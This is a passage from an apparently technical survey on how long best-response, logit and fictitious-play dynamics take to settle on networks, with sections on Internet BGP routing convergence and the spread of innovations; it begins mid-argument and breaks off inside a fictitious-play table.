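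The proofs also need independent errors, although Schwartzman's only needs the weights on each agent's own edges to be independent. Payoffs that come from a common formula violate this. If a company sets the weight of each working relationship by rank, two edges between the same ranks have the same weight. An error in the formula changes both equally, so their weights stay equal.

Rounded payoffs do not fit the model either, because a distribution that puts positive probability on a single value has no finite density. Liu and Kunisky found that this can matter in practice. When the agent with the smallest gain moved first, how the number of moves grew depended on whether the weights were continuous or lay on an evenly spaced grid. The type of weights made little difference when the agent with the largest gain moved first.

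Exact payoffs do not make settling slow if they are small whole numbers or, as the results of Ganian and colleagues imply, if agents have few neighbours and only a few different weights occur. Slow settling remains a risk when designers specify many different payoffs exactly and over a wide range. For example, a computer can easily store the weights of the 84-agent network as whole numbers, and software agents using them would make all 354,290 moves.

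## Choosing who moves when

The potential argument works only if no two neighbours move at the same time. If neighbours can move simultaneously, the same agents with the same payoffs may take exponentially longer to settle, or may never settle.

### Everyone moves at once

Larger networks, like the two agents who swap actions forever, can fail to settle if everyone always moves at once. If the five agents on the path start from 10101 and all move together, the profile alternates forever between 01010 and 10101. A minority game cycles in the same way if everyone starts on the same action, because all the agents switch to the other action together and then all switch back.

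In 1980, Goles and Olivos proved that simultaneous majority play always ends either in a stable profile or in two profiles that alternate, whatever the network and the starting profile. In the second case, some agents may keep their action while others switch every round.

The potential argument explains this if we make two copies of every agent, one for even rounds and one for odd rounds, and link each copy to the opposite copies of the agent's neighbours. If an agent has an even number of neighbours, we also link its own two copies, so that it keeps its current action in a tie. Only one set of copies updates in each round, and no two copies in that set are linked, so every switch raises the number of links whose two ends have the same action. The switching must therefore eventually stop. Each agent then has one action for even rounds and one for odd rounds, and the profile is stable if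 these are the same for every agent.

The doubled network has at most 2|E| + n links, where |E| is the number of edges in the original network. Each round before play stops adds at least one matching link, so simultaneous play reaches its final pattern within 2|E| + n rounds. On a connected network, this bound is of order |E|. Kaaser, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale (2015) trace the order-|E| bound back to Goles and Olivos in *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process*.

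In a dense network, |E| is of order n². *Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks* (Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer, 2013) shows that the worst case is close to n², although many researchers had expected it to be closer to n. The proof builds a network in which the agents on a path switch one after another, then switch back in the same order, many times.

Each agent on the path has two neighbours there and, in effect, one vote from outside. It switches once the outside vote and the agent before it both favour the other action, so a run of switches along the path takes one round per agent. The outside votes come from groups called transistors. A transistor of size k has only 2k + 3 agents but can influence about k² agents on the path. When a run reaches the end, it makes the next transistor switch, which reverses the outside vote and starts a new run. With k transistors, the path of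 about k² agents goes through k runs, which take about k³ rounds. The whole network has on the order of k² agents, so the time grows as n^1.5, where n is the number of agents. Applying the same trick repeatedly to the whole network brings the exponent close to 2.

Frischknecht and colleagues also simulated these networks. The number of rounds grew quadratically, but with a very small constant.

| Agents (n) | Rounds | Rounds divided by n² |
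|---|---|---|
| 494 | 310 | 0.0013 |
| 2,010 | 5,701 | 0.0014 |
| 5,518 | 45,985 | 0.0015 |

Simultaneous play can also reach its final pattern quickly on dense networks. If every agent is linked to every other, it takes at most one round. That pattern may not be stable, though. In a group of 100 split evenly, each agent has 49 neighbours on its own side and 50 on the other, so all 100 switch in every round.

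### Predicting the time for a given network

For a given network and starting profile, a computer can find the settling time by simulating play, which takes at most about 2|E| + n rounds. Finding the slowest starting profile is much harder. Kaaser and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any starting profile on a given network takes at least k rounds. Their proof converts a logical formula with v variables into a network where a signal travels along a chain of agents. The signal reaches the end only if the starting profile encodes values that make the formula true, in which case play takes 4v + 4 rounds. If no such values exist, play always ends sooner.

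They also give an upper bound that a computer can find quickly. Agents with the same neighbours behave almost identically, so the calculation replaces each group of them with one or two agents. Suppose 1,000 agents belong to ten groups of 100, and each is linked to everyone outside its own group. The full network has 450,000 edges, but the reduced network has only 20 agents and 180 edges, and the bound is 131 rounds.

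Even when the starting actions are known, there may be no way to predict play much faster than by simulating it round by round. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, 2026) considers agents on a square grid that wraps around at the edges, each with four neighbours. It proves that predicting one agent's action at a given time is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Using many processors at once therefore cannot speed up the prediction dramatically unless it can do so for all of these problems. Moore had conjectured in 1997 that a fast parallel method exists.

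The proof builds a computer circuit out of agents on the grid. The main difficulty was letting two signals cross without mixing, since agents who follow the majority tend to erase differences. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson solved this by encoding information in timing, so that a signal arriving on schedule means "true" and one arriving two rounds late means "false".

The schedule also affects how hard it is to predict whether a particular agent will ever switch. When all agents move at once, a simulation gives the answer in polynomial time. When fixed blocks of agents take turns, with everyone in a block moving at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete on general networks, according to a result by Goles and colleagues that Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson report. Unless P equals PSPACE, play in blocks therefore cannot always reach a short repeating pattern in polynomial time.

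If an adversary can choose any set of agents to move at each step, the time to settle has no upper bound. Frischknecht and colleagues give the example of a star, in which a central agent is the only neighbour of each of the others. Suppose the centre starts on one action and everyone else on the other. They keep swapping actions as long as the adversary activates all of them together. Play stops once the adversary activates the centre alone, but it can postpone that step indefinitely.

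### Moving independently at random

People rarely all move at once or strictly one at a time. Penna and Viennot study a schedule in between, in which each agent independently gets a turn with probability p at each step. Agents who get a turn at the same step all respond to the current profile.

Two agents who start on different actions now settle as soon as exactly one of them moves. This takes 1/(2p(1 − p)) steps on average, which is 2 steps for p = ½. The average is about 50 steps for p = 0.01, because usually neither agent moves, and also for p = 0.99, because usually both do.

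On a larger network, p must be small enough that neighbours rarely move at the same time. Suppose U agents currently want to switch and no agent has more than Δ neighbours. Call an edge a conflict if its two agents play different actions. The expected change in the number of conflicts follows from three steps.

1. An agent who wants to switch would remove at least one conflict by switching alone. If we ignore simultaneous moves, the expected reduction is therefore at least pU.
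2. If two neighbours in conflict both switch, their edge is still a conflict, although step 1 counted it as one conflict removed for each of them. The estimate is then too high by 2. This happens with probability p² for each such edge. If two matching neighbours both switch, the estimate errs in the other direction, so we can ignore this case.
3. There are at most ΔU/2 edges between agents who want to switch, so the correction is at most p²ΔU.

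The number of conflicts therefore falls by at least pU(1 − pΔ) per step on average. This is positive if p is below 1/Δ. Until play stops, U is at least 1, so from a start with C conflicts the expected time is at most

C / (p(1 − pΔ)) steps.

The bound is lowest at p = 1/(2Δ), where it is 4ΔC. For 100 agents with four neighbours each and all 200 edges in conflict, that is 3,200 steps with p = ⅛. On average, 12.5 agents get a turn at each step, so this amounts to 400 rounds of 100 turns. When agents are drawn one at a time, the bound is 20,000 steps, or 200 rounds. Letting agents move independently therefore doubles the bound on the number of turns, but if every step takes equally long, it cuts the bound on waiting time to about a sixth.

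Agents do not have to know Δ. Penna and Viennot prove a similar bound when each agent moves with a probability somewhat below 1/(2d), where d is its own number of neighbours. If agents can first announce that they want to switch, each can base its probability on how many of its conflicting neighbours also want to switch. This removes the factor Δ from the bound. In one of their examples, a dense group of agents with a series of paths attached, announcing reduces the time from order n^1.5 to order n.

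When edges have different whole-number weights, the bound grows with the square of the largest total weight of the edges at any one agent. It gives no useful limit for Michel and Scott's network, where the weights grow exponentially and no schedule can shorten the run.

### Two groups that chase each other

If p is too large for the number of neighbours, play can take exponentially long even when every weight is 1. Penna and Viennot show this on the complete bipartite graph, which has two groups of n agents, each linked to everyone in the other group and nobody in their own. For example, the groups could be buyers and sellers choosing between two marketplaces, where each buyer wants to be where most sellers are and each seller wants to be where most buyers are.

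Suppose a share α of the buyers use marketplace 1 and the same share of the sellers use marketplace 2, where α is more than half. The buyers on marketplace 1 then want to move to marketplace 2, and a fraction p of them do. The share of buyers on marketplace 2 becomes

1 − α + pα.

If this equals α, the buyers are split as before but with the marketplaces swapped. Solving for α gives

α = 1/(2 − p).

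The same happens to the sellers, so the two groups' majorities are still in different positions, and the next step reverses them again.

For p = ½, α is two thirds. With 300 agents in each group, 200 buyers are on marketplace 1 and 100 on marketplace 2. Half of the 200 move, which leaves 100 buyers on marketplace 1 and 200 on marketplace 2. Meanwhile, 100 sellers move in the opposite direction, so most buyers and most sellers are still on different marketplaces.

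The number who move actually varies, since each agent's turn is random. But the deviations do not build up, because each step halves the existing deviation on average and reverses its direction. If 210 buyers are in the majority instead of 200, about 105 of them stay behind, so the next majority has about 195 and the one after that has about 202 or 203.

The swapping ends only when, by chance, one group's majority fails to move across. Both groups then have their majority on the same marketplace, and the remaining agents soon join them. This rarely happens. While the swapping continues, a buyer in the minority is in the majority after the next step, because other buyers join it. A buyer in the majority stays in the majority if it gets a turn and drops into the minority if it does not, each with probability ½. In the long run, each buyer is therefore in the majority two thirds of the time,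 independently of the other buyers, and the size of the majority varies like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time.

The swapping stops when no more than half of these tosses come up heads. This happens about 4% of the time with 30 tosses and about twice in a billion times with 300. The table gives the approximate average time until one of the two groups fails to move its majority across.

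| Agents in each group | Steps | At one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 12 seconds |
| 100 | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| 300 | 260 million | 8 years |
| 600 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 540 million years |

The settling time grows exponentially, even though the game could settle within 2n moves if agents took turns. If each of the 300 buyers and 300 sellers moves with probability 1/600 at each step instead of ½, play settles in about 4,000 steps. The self-reproducing split is then 50.04%, or about 150.1 of 300 agents, so normal random variation is enough to break it.

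On this graph, every agent has n neighbours, so the guarantee of fast convergence covers values of p below 1/n. Penna and Viennot proved exponential time when p shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3). They left open what happens when p is between 1/n and n^(−1/3).

### Internet routing

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find routes to each other. For each destination, a network picks the route its policy ranks highest among those its neighbours have announced, then announces its choice to its neighbours. This is best-response play with routes as the actions, except that a neighbour's latest announcement may be out of date.

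Suppose networks A and B each have a direct link to a destination, but each prefers to send its traffic through the other. There are two stable outcomes, one where A uses its direct link and B goes through A, and one with the roles reversed. If both start on their direct links and update together, each receives the other's direct route and switches to going through the other. Each neighbour's new route then leads back to the network receiving it, so both networks reject these routes as loops and return to their direct links. They keep switching, like the pair of agents who swap actions.

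Sami, Schapira and Zohar proved in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* (2009) that in any routing system with at least two stable outcomes, some order of events makes the routes oscillate forever, even though every network keeps choosing routes and hearing from all its neighbours.

Their proof colours each possible state of the system. A state is red if play from it must end in one particular stable outcome, blue if it must end in another, and purple if more than one outcome is still possible. The state before any announcement is purple. From any purple state, every event, such as A choosing its route, can happen at some point without settling the outcome. Suppose instead that some event would settle the outcome whenever it happened. If it led to red when it happened right away, it would have to lead to blue after some sequence of other events, because blue was still possible.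 Somewhere in that sequence, it would lead to red just before one of the other events and to blue just after it. But these two events lead to the same state in either order, if necessary after repeating one of them, and that state cannot be both red and blue. A schedule can therefore keep including every event without settling the outcome. Since there are finitely many purple states, play eventually returns to one of them and can repeat from there.

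The theorem shows that endless oscillation is possible, but not that it is likely. In the example, the switching stops as soon as one network chooses first and the other learns of that choice in time.

### How long routing can take

Routing always settles if the networks' preferences contain no "dispute wheel", a circle of networks that each prefer a route through the next one to their own. Sami and colleagues measure the time in phases. In a phase, every network hears from all its neighbours and then chooses a route at least once. Without a dispute wheel, routing among n networks settles within n phases.

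It can take that long even if no route has more than two links. Suppose every network has a direct link to the destination but prefers to go through the network numbered one lower, provided that network uses its direct link. When network 1 comes online and starts using its direct link, network 2 switches to going through network 1. Network 3 can then no longer use network 2's direct link and switches to its own, which makes network 4 switch, and so on. If all networks update together, only one changes its route in each phase.

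For commercial networks, a much smaller bound often applies. Many networks pay a larger network, their provider, to carry their traffic. A common model assumes that networks prefer routes through their customers, who pay for the traffic. It also assumes that networks do not offer one provider a route through another, and that no network is indirectly its own provider. Sami and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, routing settles within 2α + 2 phases, where α is the length of the longest chain of customers and providers. They cite estimates of three to five levels for the Internet, which gives about 8 to 12 phases regardless of the number of networks.

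The length of a phase depends mainly on a timer called the minimum route advertisement interval, or MRAI. After a router announces a route to a neighbour, it must wait for the timer to run out before announcing another route to the same destination. It then sends only its current choice and skips any it made in between. The traditional setting is 30 seconds, with some random variation. At 30 seconds a phase, 12 phases take six minutes.

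No one can shorten every router's timer at once, so trying to speed up convergence this way would mix long and short timers. Fabrikant, Syed and Rexford showed in *There's something about MRAI* (2011) that such a mix can make convergence exponentially worse, in both the number of announcements and the number of times that routers act. If all timers are equal, convergence time is linear in the worst case.

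*Optimizing MRAI on Large Scale BGP Networks* (Milani, Segata and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens on a chain of routers X0, X1, X2 and so on. Each router can reach the one before it directly or by a detour through a side router, and its policy ranks some detours above a direct route that has become worse. The process starts when the best link from X0 to the destination fails.

1. X0 announces its new route to X1 and to the side router between them at the same time.
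2. X1 still has the side router's old announcement and prefers that route, which no longer exists. It switches to it and announces this to X2.
3. A moment later, the side router sends its correction. X1 now knows the right route but has to wait for its timer before it can tell X2.
4. X2 goes through the same steps for each of the two announcements it gets from X1. If its own timer is short enough, it sends two announcements for each, or four in total. The next router sends eight.

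With equal timers, X2 is usually still waiting when X1 sends its correction, so the announcements do not multiply in this way. Milani and colleagues tested this with real BGP software on a chain of 17 routers. In the second row of the table, the timers start at 30 seconds and halve at each stage of the chain.

| Timers | Announcements, on average | Time until routes settled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds everywhere | 88.5 | 156 seconds |
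| Halved at each stage | 201.3 | 23 seconds |
| None | 133 | 0.2 seconds |

Halving the timers more than doubled the number of announcements, but the routes settled much sooner. So the exponential result applies to the routers' work, while the elapsed time grows only linearly with the slowest timer. The difference in units also explains why Karloff found exponentially slow convergence in 2004 while Sami and colleagues found a linear bound. Karloff counted single events, and Sami and colleagues counted phases, each of which can contain a great many events.

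The range of the timers also limits the damage, much as the range of the weights does in a minority game. If the slowest timer is r times as long as the fastest, Fabrikant and colleagues show that no router acts more than about nr times. Doubling the announcements at 20 successive stages would take timers that differ by a factor of about a million. More realistically, if some operators cut their timers from 30 seconds to a tenth of a second and others did not, the routes might settle no sooner, but routers could send up to 300 times as many announcements. If the timers vary randomly, the expected number of announcements still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent.

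### What measurements show

The first large measurements of BGP showed that it converges slowly. For *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (2000), Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues spent two years deliberately announcing and withdrawing routes through five large Internet providers. When a route failed and traffic had to move to a backup, the routes took three minutes on average to settle, and sometimes up to fifteen. New and improved routes spread much faster because a better route replaces the old one directly, whereas after a failure routers try a series of outdated alternatives before they find one that works.

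Labovitz and colleagues also calculated a worst case in which the number of states routing passes through grows with the factorial of the number of networks. It assumes that every network is linked to every other and that messages arrive in the order that makes outdated routes persist longest. They considered this case unlikely in practice.

More recent figures are lower. APNIC, the registry that allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *BGP updates in 2024* (2025) that the average time for a route to settle rose to 80 seconds in 2019 and 2020 but was down to between 25 and 35 seconds in 2024. Its *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) gives the latest daily averages as 20 to 45 seconds. These figures cover all kinds of route changes, measured from a single place, so we cannot compare them directly with the three minutes for failures alone. When Milani and colleagues emulated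 12,000 networks with 30-second timers and chose changes that affected as many networks as possible, the routes took about 220 seconds to settle.

Between 2011 and 2026, the number of IPv4 address blocks that networks announce grew from 300,000 to 1.2 million, but the time to settle did not grow with it. APNIC attributes this to the Internet's shape, in which a few very well-connected networks link a far larger number of small ones. New networks mostly attach to this core, so the average route has hardly become longer. This fits the bound of 2α + 2 phases, which depends on the depth of the hierarchy, not on the number of networks.

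The slow examples need conditions that rarely occur together. Long chains of customers and providers are uncommon, and commercial interests usually prevent dispute wheels. Most timers also seem to be similar, since APNIC describes 27 to 30 seconds as the common range. *There's something about MRAI* (Rexford, 2011) notes that the exponential problem disappears within connected regions where all timers are equal. It also disappears if networks rank routes only by which neighbour they go through.

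But some routes do keep changing. In December 2025, less than 5% of the unstable address blocks caused half of all BGP updates, and some of them stayed unstable for weeks. APNIC thinks much of the instability probably comes from networks with conflicting policies for dividing traffic between routes. The timer does not stop these oscillations, but it limits each router to about one announcement per neighbour every 30 seconds for each of these blocks, so they barely affect the rest of the Internet.

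## Allowing for mistakes in agents' responses

In the models so far, agents pick a best response whenever they get a turn, whatever the schedule. People and machines sometimes pick something worse because they misread their payoffs, experiment or slip. Such mistakes add chance to every choice, whereas smoothed analysis adds it only to the payoffs, once, before play begins. Agents can therefore leave a stable profile after reaching it, so play never stops for good.

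### Logit response

In logit dynamics, which the economist Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action. It picks action y with probability proportional to e^(βu(y)), where u(y) is what y would earn against the others' current actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses blindly, and as β grows its choice approaches a best response. With two actions, it picks the worse one with probability

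1 / (1 + e^(βL)),

where L is the payoff it gives up. At β = 1, this is 27% for a loss of 1, 12% for a loss of 2 and 1.8% for a loss of 4.

Over a long period, the share of time that play spends in each profile approaches a fixed long-run distribution, whatever the start. For games with a potential, this distribution has a simple formula. It is easiest to write if we reverse the sign of the potential and treat it as a cost C, which falls when an agent gains. In the equal-weight coordination game, C is the number of conflicting edges. The long-run probability of a profile x is

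e^(−βC(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional conflicting edge therefore makes a profile e^β times less likely. On the equal-weight path of five agents, the two profiles in which everyone agrees have a combined probability of 29% at β = 1, 60% at β = 2 and 82% at β = 3. The other 30 profiles share the rest.

### Reaching, leaving and mixing

Since play no longer stops, "convergence time" can mean several things.

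- The hitting time is how long play takes to first reach a given profile.
- The escape time is how long it takes to leave a profile, or the set of similar profiles around it.
- The mixing time is how long it takes until the probability of every event is within ¼ of its long-run value, whatever the starting profile.

Suppose two agents in a coordination game both play 0, and β is 3. Each revision is a mistake with probability 4.7%, so the agents first disagree after 21 steps on average. They then return to 0 about as often as they move on to 1, so they take 44 steps on average to first agree on 1. The mixing time is only 15 steps. By then the agents are still about 72% likely to both be playing 0, which is close enough to the long-run value of 48% to meet the definition of mixing.

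All three times grow roughly like e^β in this game. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) proves such exponential bounds on the mixing time for two-player coordination games, and notes that they also hold when the players want to make different choices.

### The barrier between two agreements

Suppose 20 agents on a complete graph all play 0, and we want to know how long it takes until they all play 1. When k of them have switched, k(20 − k) edges are in conflict. This number rises from 19 after one switch to 100 after ten, then falls. Every route from all 0 to all 1 therefore passes through a profile with 100 conflicting edges. Each such profile is e^(100β) times less likely than full agreement, so the wait grows roughly like e^(100β).

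On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, the agents can switch one after another around the circle. At most two edges then conflict at any time, and the waiting time grows like e^(2β).

In *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012), Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues proved that this reasoning works for every game with a potential. For each pair of profiles, they find the route along which the potential rises least above its starting level. The barrier ζ is the largest such rise over all pairs. For large β, the mixing time is e^(βζ), up to a relative error in the exponent that vanishes as β grows. On a ring of n agents, they show that the mixing time is between order e^(2β) and order e^(2β) · n log n steps.

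The exponent doesn't account for how many routes cross the barrier or how often play turns back. On the ring, an agent at the end of a block of switched agents has one neighbour playing each action, so it is effectively equally likely to choose either. The block therefore grows and shrinks at random, and only about one block in 20 covers the whole ring. The next table includes these effects.

| 20 agents | Chance of a mistake when all neighbours agree | Average wait, in single revisions |
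|---|---|---|
| Ring, β = 3 | 0.25% | about 10,000 |
| Complete graph, β = 3 | 2 × 10^−25 | 5 × 10^125 |
| Complete graph, β = 0.316 | 0.25% | 4.6 billion |

Using the same β puts the complete graph at a disadvantage, because an agent there would lose 19 by deviating from unanimous neighbours, compared with only 2 on the ring. The last row lowers β for the complete graph until its agents are as error-prone as those on the ring, but the complete graph still takes several hundred thousand times as long.

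For other networks, the agents can be placed in a line in the order in which they switch. The barrier for that order is the largest number of edges that cross any point in the line, and the network's cutwidth is the lowest barrier among all orders. The cutwidth is 2 for the ring and 100 for the complete graph of 20 agents. Auletta and colleagues show that the mixing time on any network is at most a polynomial times e^(2χβ), where χ is the cutwidth. This bound can be loose, since its exponential factor is e^(4β) for the ring. Ferraioli and colleagues proved a similar bound for opinion games, with nearly matching lower bounds for complete graphs and complete bipartite graphs.

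### Spreading a better action

A new technology usually has a higher payoff than the old one. Suppose two neighbours get a payoff of 1 each if both use the old technology, 1 + α each if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. An agent prefers the new technology once at least 1/(2 + α) of its neighbours use it. This share is less than half, which makes the new technology "risk-dominant" in game theory. If mistakes are rare, almost everyone uses it in the long run.

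Ellison compared how soon this happens on a complete graph and on a ring, using a simpler model in which a mistake is equally likely however much payoff the agent loses by it. Suppose 100 agents all revise in every period and err 5% of the time, and α is 0.5, so that an agent adopts once 40% of its neighbours have. On a complete graph, the new action doesn't spread until about 40 agents err in the same period, which happens about once in 10^25 periods. On a ring, one adopting neighbour is enough. Some pair of adjacent agents errs together every four or five periods, and each then gives the other a reason to keep the new action. The block grows at both ends, so the new action covers the ring within about 50 periods, apart from the roughly 5% of agents who err in any given period.

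Ellison's two networks differ in both the number of neighbours and who those neighbours are. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, showed that the number of neighbours does not determine how long agents take to settle. They analysed logit response on general networks and measured the barrier along an order of adoption by counting the links between adopters and non-adopters, then subtracting a bonus for the agents who have already adopted. They proved that the easiest route never requires an adopter to switch back. Settling may take longest from a start in which most agents have adopted but one tightly linked group has not.

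On a square grid, the bonus limits the barrier. A block of k × k adopters has 4k conflicting edges around it, and each of its 2k(k − 1) internal edges lowers the cost by α. With α = 0.25, the cost of a square block rises to 10 above its starting level at k = 4 and 5, returns to that level at k = 9, and then keeps falling. Adding agents one at a time raises the peak slightly, to 12. Once chance has produced a block large enough to pass the peak, the block tends to grow until it covers the grid, so the barrier is the same for a hundred agents as for a million. On a complete graph of 100 agents with the same α, the barrier is about 2,230.

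Montanari and Saberi obtained the following growth rates. The wait is exponential in the barrier.

| Network of n agents | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Grid, or any network in a fixed number of dimensions with only short links | Bounded |
| Grid with random extra links that are mostly short | At least of order log n / log log n |
| Grid with random extra links that are often long, small α | Of order n |
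| Random network with k neighbours per agent, α below k − 2 | Of order n |

Even when a grid and a random network both give each agent four neighbours, the wait is bounded on the grid but exponential in n on the random network. In the random network, any small group of adopters has most of its links to outsiders, who draw it back to the old action. In the second row, the new action spreads easily at first, but small, highly connected groups hold out at the end.

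*The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (Young, 1999) gives a sufficient condition for fast spread, which Montanari and Saberi restate in terms of cost. The condition requires groups of at most k agents in which the cost is lowest when the whole group adopts, even if everyone outside keeps the old action. If a sequence of such groups covers the network, the barrier is at most of order k², regardless of the population size. On the grid with α = 0.25, a block of 10 × 10 agents is such a group.

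### Why well-connected networks can be slow to change

These results apply to conventions, which spread differently from news. An agent needs a sufficient share of its neighbours to have changed convention before it does, and links to distant agents, who mostly still follow the old one, make that share harder to reach. News tends to travel fastest through well-connected networks because one informed contact is enough to pass it on.

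*Behavioral alignment in social networks* finds that coordination systems reach equilibrium more slowly when the average path between two agents is longer. A mixed population on a dense network can therefore settle on a convention quickly, even though it can then take extremely long to switch to another.

The reversal also requires agents to choose between discrete actions. In *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), agents can take any position on a continuous scale. They can move towards each other in small steps with no barrier to cross, and the complete graph converges faster than the ring.

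Even with two actions, the advantage of local links depends on how rare mistakes are. Eckles and Mossel (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, argue that earlier work favoured clustered networks because it assumed no noise or let the noise shrink to zero. In their simulations on hundreds of real social networks, behaviour spread faster when links were randomly rewired or added than when links were added between people with a common contact. The two findings are compatible because Montanari and Saberi's formula for the wait is exact only as β goes to infinity, that is, as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In a real population with a moderate error rate, relying on the low-noise theory may lead to adding the wrong links.

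### Fast spread on any network

Planners rarely know the whole network, and it keeps changing. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, therefore looked for conditions that guarantee fast spread on every network. In their version of logit response, an agent's error rate depends on the share of its neighbours who have adopted rather than the number. They measure noise by the initial error rate ε, the probability that an agent adopts when none of its neighbours has.

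Suppose ε is 5% and α is 1.5. An agent then adopts with probability 13% if a tenth of its neighbours have adopted, 29% if a fifth have, and 54% if three tenths have. Each probability is higher than the share of its neighbours who have adopted. Kreindler and Young draw a straight line below the whole response curve, which lets them average over agents who see different shares. If this line is above ½ when half the neighbours have adopted, adoption rises on average whenever adopters are a minority.

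If the error rate ε is at least 5% and the gain α is above 0.83, the time until a majority adopts the new technology has an upper bound that holds for networks of any structure and size. If the gain is at least 1.5, that time is less than 80 revisions per agent. In an example where ε is 10% and the new technology is twice as good as the old one, people who review their choice once a week widely adopt it in less than seven months.

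The guarantee weakens quickly as mistakes become rarer. By the same calculation, an error rate of 1% requires a gain of more than 6, so the new action's payoff must be over seven times the old one's. If no agent has more than D neighbours, a 2011 result by Young guarantees fast spread for every α above D − 2, however rare mistakes are, because one adopting neighbour is then enough to make adoption the best response. This threshold is sharp, since spread is slow on Montanari and Saberi's random networks with k neighbours per agent for every α below k − 2.

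When networks are irregular, Kreindler and Young weight adopters by their number of neighbours, so in a star the central agent's adoption alone counts for half the weighted total. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2019), Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues proved a bound for the unweighted share of adopters. Their bound also covers one-way influence, networks that change during play, and many other distributions of mistakes, but it is higher. With ε = 5% and α = 1.5, it is about 420 revisions per agent instead of 80. They also show that if the gain or the noise is too small, the wait can grow without limit as the network grows.

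### Populations that only look settled

A population is metastable if it stays close to one pattern of behaviour for a very long time even though its long-run distribution is different. In the last row of the table for 20 agents, agents on the complete graph keep one convention for about 230 million rounds on average, which is more than four million years if everyone reviews their choice once a week. The long-run distribution gives both conventions the same probability, but anyone who observed the group for a decade would almost certainly see only one.

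Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues made this idea precise in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011). They call a probability distribution over profiles (ε, T)-metastable if play that starts from it stays within ε of it for at least T steps, where ε is now a tolerance, not an error rate. The pseudo-mixing time is the number of steps play needs to get within ε of the distribution from a given profile. The distribution is a useful forecast only if the pseudo-mixing time is short and T is large.

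On a complete graph where neither action is better, each of the two agreements is metastable for longer than any polynomial in n, provided that β is large compared with (log n)/n. If one action has a clear enough lead at the start, play approaches agreement on it in polynomial time. On a ring, play also approaches a metastable distribution in polynomial time, but this distribution is a mixture of the two agreements. If neither action is better, the probability of each agreement is close to the share of agents who started on that action. For example, if 14 of 20 agents start on 1, the group will first agree on 1 with a probability of about 70%, which also follows from the coin tosses at the ends of the blocks. If one action is better, a fixed number of initial adopters makes agreement on it almost certain, however large the ring.

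In such cases, the starting profile predicts behaviour over any realistic period better than the long-run distribution does. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) therefore argues that researchers should identify both the first equilibrium a population reaches and its long-run equilibrium, since the first may be locked in indefinitely.

### How much noise, and what kind

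More noise lets agents move between conventions faster but also weakens their agreement on either one. On a large complete graph where neither action is better, the mixing time stops being exponential when β falls below about 2/n. At that threshold, an agent whose neighbours all agree errs about 12% of the time, and the population stays divided roughly in half instead of holding either convention. On the ring of 20 agents, lowering β from 3 to 1 cuts the time it takes for the starting profile's influence to fade from about 200 rounds to four, but the share of time in which all 20 agree falls from 67% to 0.4%. The same trade-off applies when noise is added deliberately to speed up agreement.

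In some games, the mixing time stays bounded however rare mistakes become. Auletta and colleagues proved this for games in which every agent has a dominant action, one always at least as good as any other. If each agent has m actions, an agent who revises picks its dominant action with probability at least 1/m, so eventually all agents do so in succession. For n agents, the bound is of order m^n · n log n, which can still be very large. In their example, everyone loses 1 unless all n agents play 0. An agent has a reason to prefer 0 only when all the others already play it, so the group must reach all 0s almost by chance.

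The assumption about mistakes changes the estimated wait most on dense networks. If the error rate depends on the total payoff lost, the exponent of the wait on a complete graph grows like n², because each mistake loses more payoff in a larger population. If the error rate depends on the payoff lost per neighbour, or is the same for all mistakes, the exponent grows only like n. Doubling a large population roughly squares the wait in these two cases, instead of raising it to the fourth power as in the first. Arieli and colleagues cite experiments by Mäs and Nax in which people made mistakes less often when they stood to lose more. This is evidence against a constant error rate, but it does not show whether the error rate depends on the total loss or the loss per neighbour.

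The contrast between networks depends less on this choice. Montanari and Saberi proved that, under a broad class of noisy responses including Ellison's, agents settle quickly on grids and slowly on networks where every small group has enough outside neighbours. Their results allow all agents to revise at once. Noise also prevents the endless swapping that simultaneous best responses can cause, since a mistake eventually breaks the pattern. However, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues found in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (2012) that simultaneous logit responses can lead to a very different long-run distribution. If the network splits into two groups with links only between them, the average number of agents on each action is the same as when agents revise one at a time. But when two agents who both want to match revise simultaneously, they can spend as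 much time swapping actions as agreeing.

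## Agents that respond to the whole history of play

Agents that use best response or logit response react only to their neighbours' current actions. People often judge others by their past behaviour instead, and many learning programs choose actions by adding up past payoffs. One odd move rarely misleads such agents, but they can take far longer to settle.

### Fictitious play

The mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. In each round, all agents choose at the same time. Each agent works out how often its neighbours have played each action so far and picks the action with the highest payoff against those frequencies, which is also the action that would have earned the most in total over all past rounds.

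Suppose two agents each earn 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. They start on different actions and keep their current action in a tie.

| Round | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Agent 1's record so far | Agent 2's record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | one 0, no 1s | no 0s, one 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | one 0, one 1 | one 0, one 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | one 0, two 1s | two 0s, one 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | two 0s, two 1s | two 0s, two 1s |
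| 5 | 0 | 1 | three 0s, two 1s | two 0s, three 1s |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | three 0s, three 1s | three 0s, three 1s |

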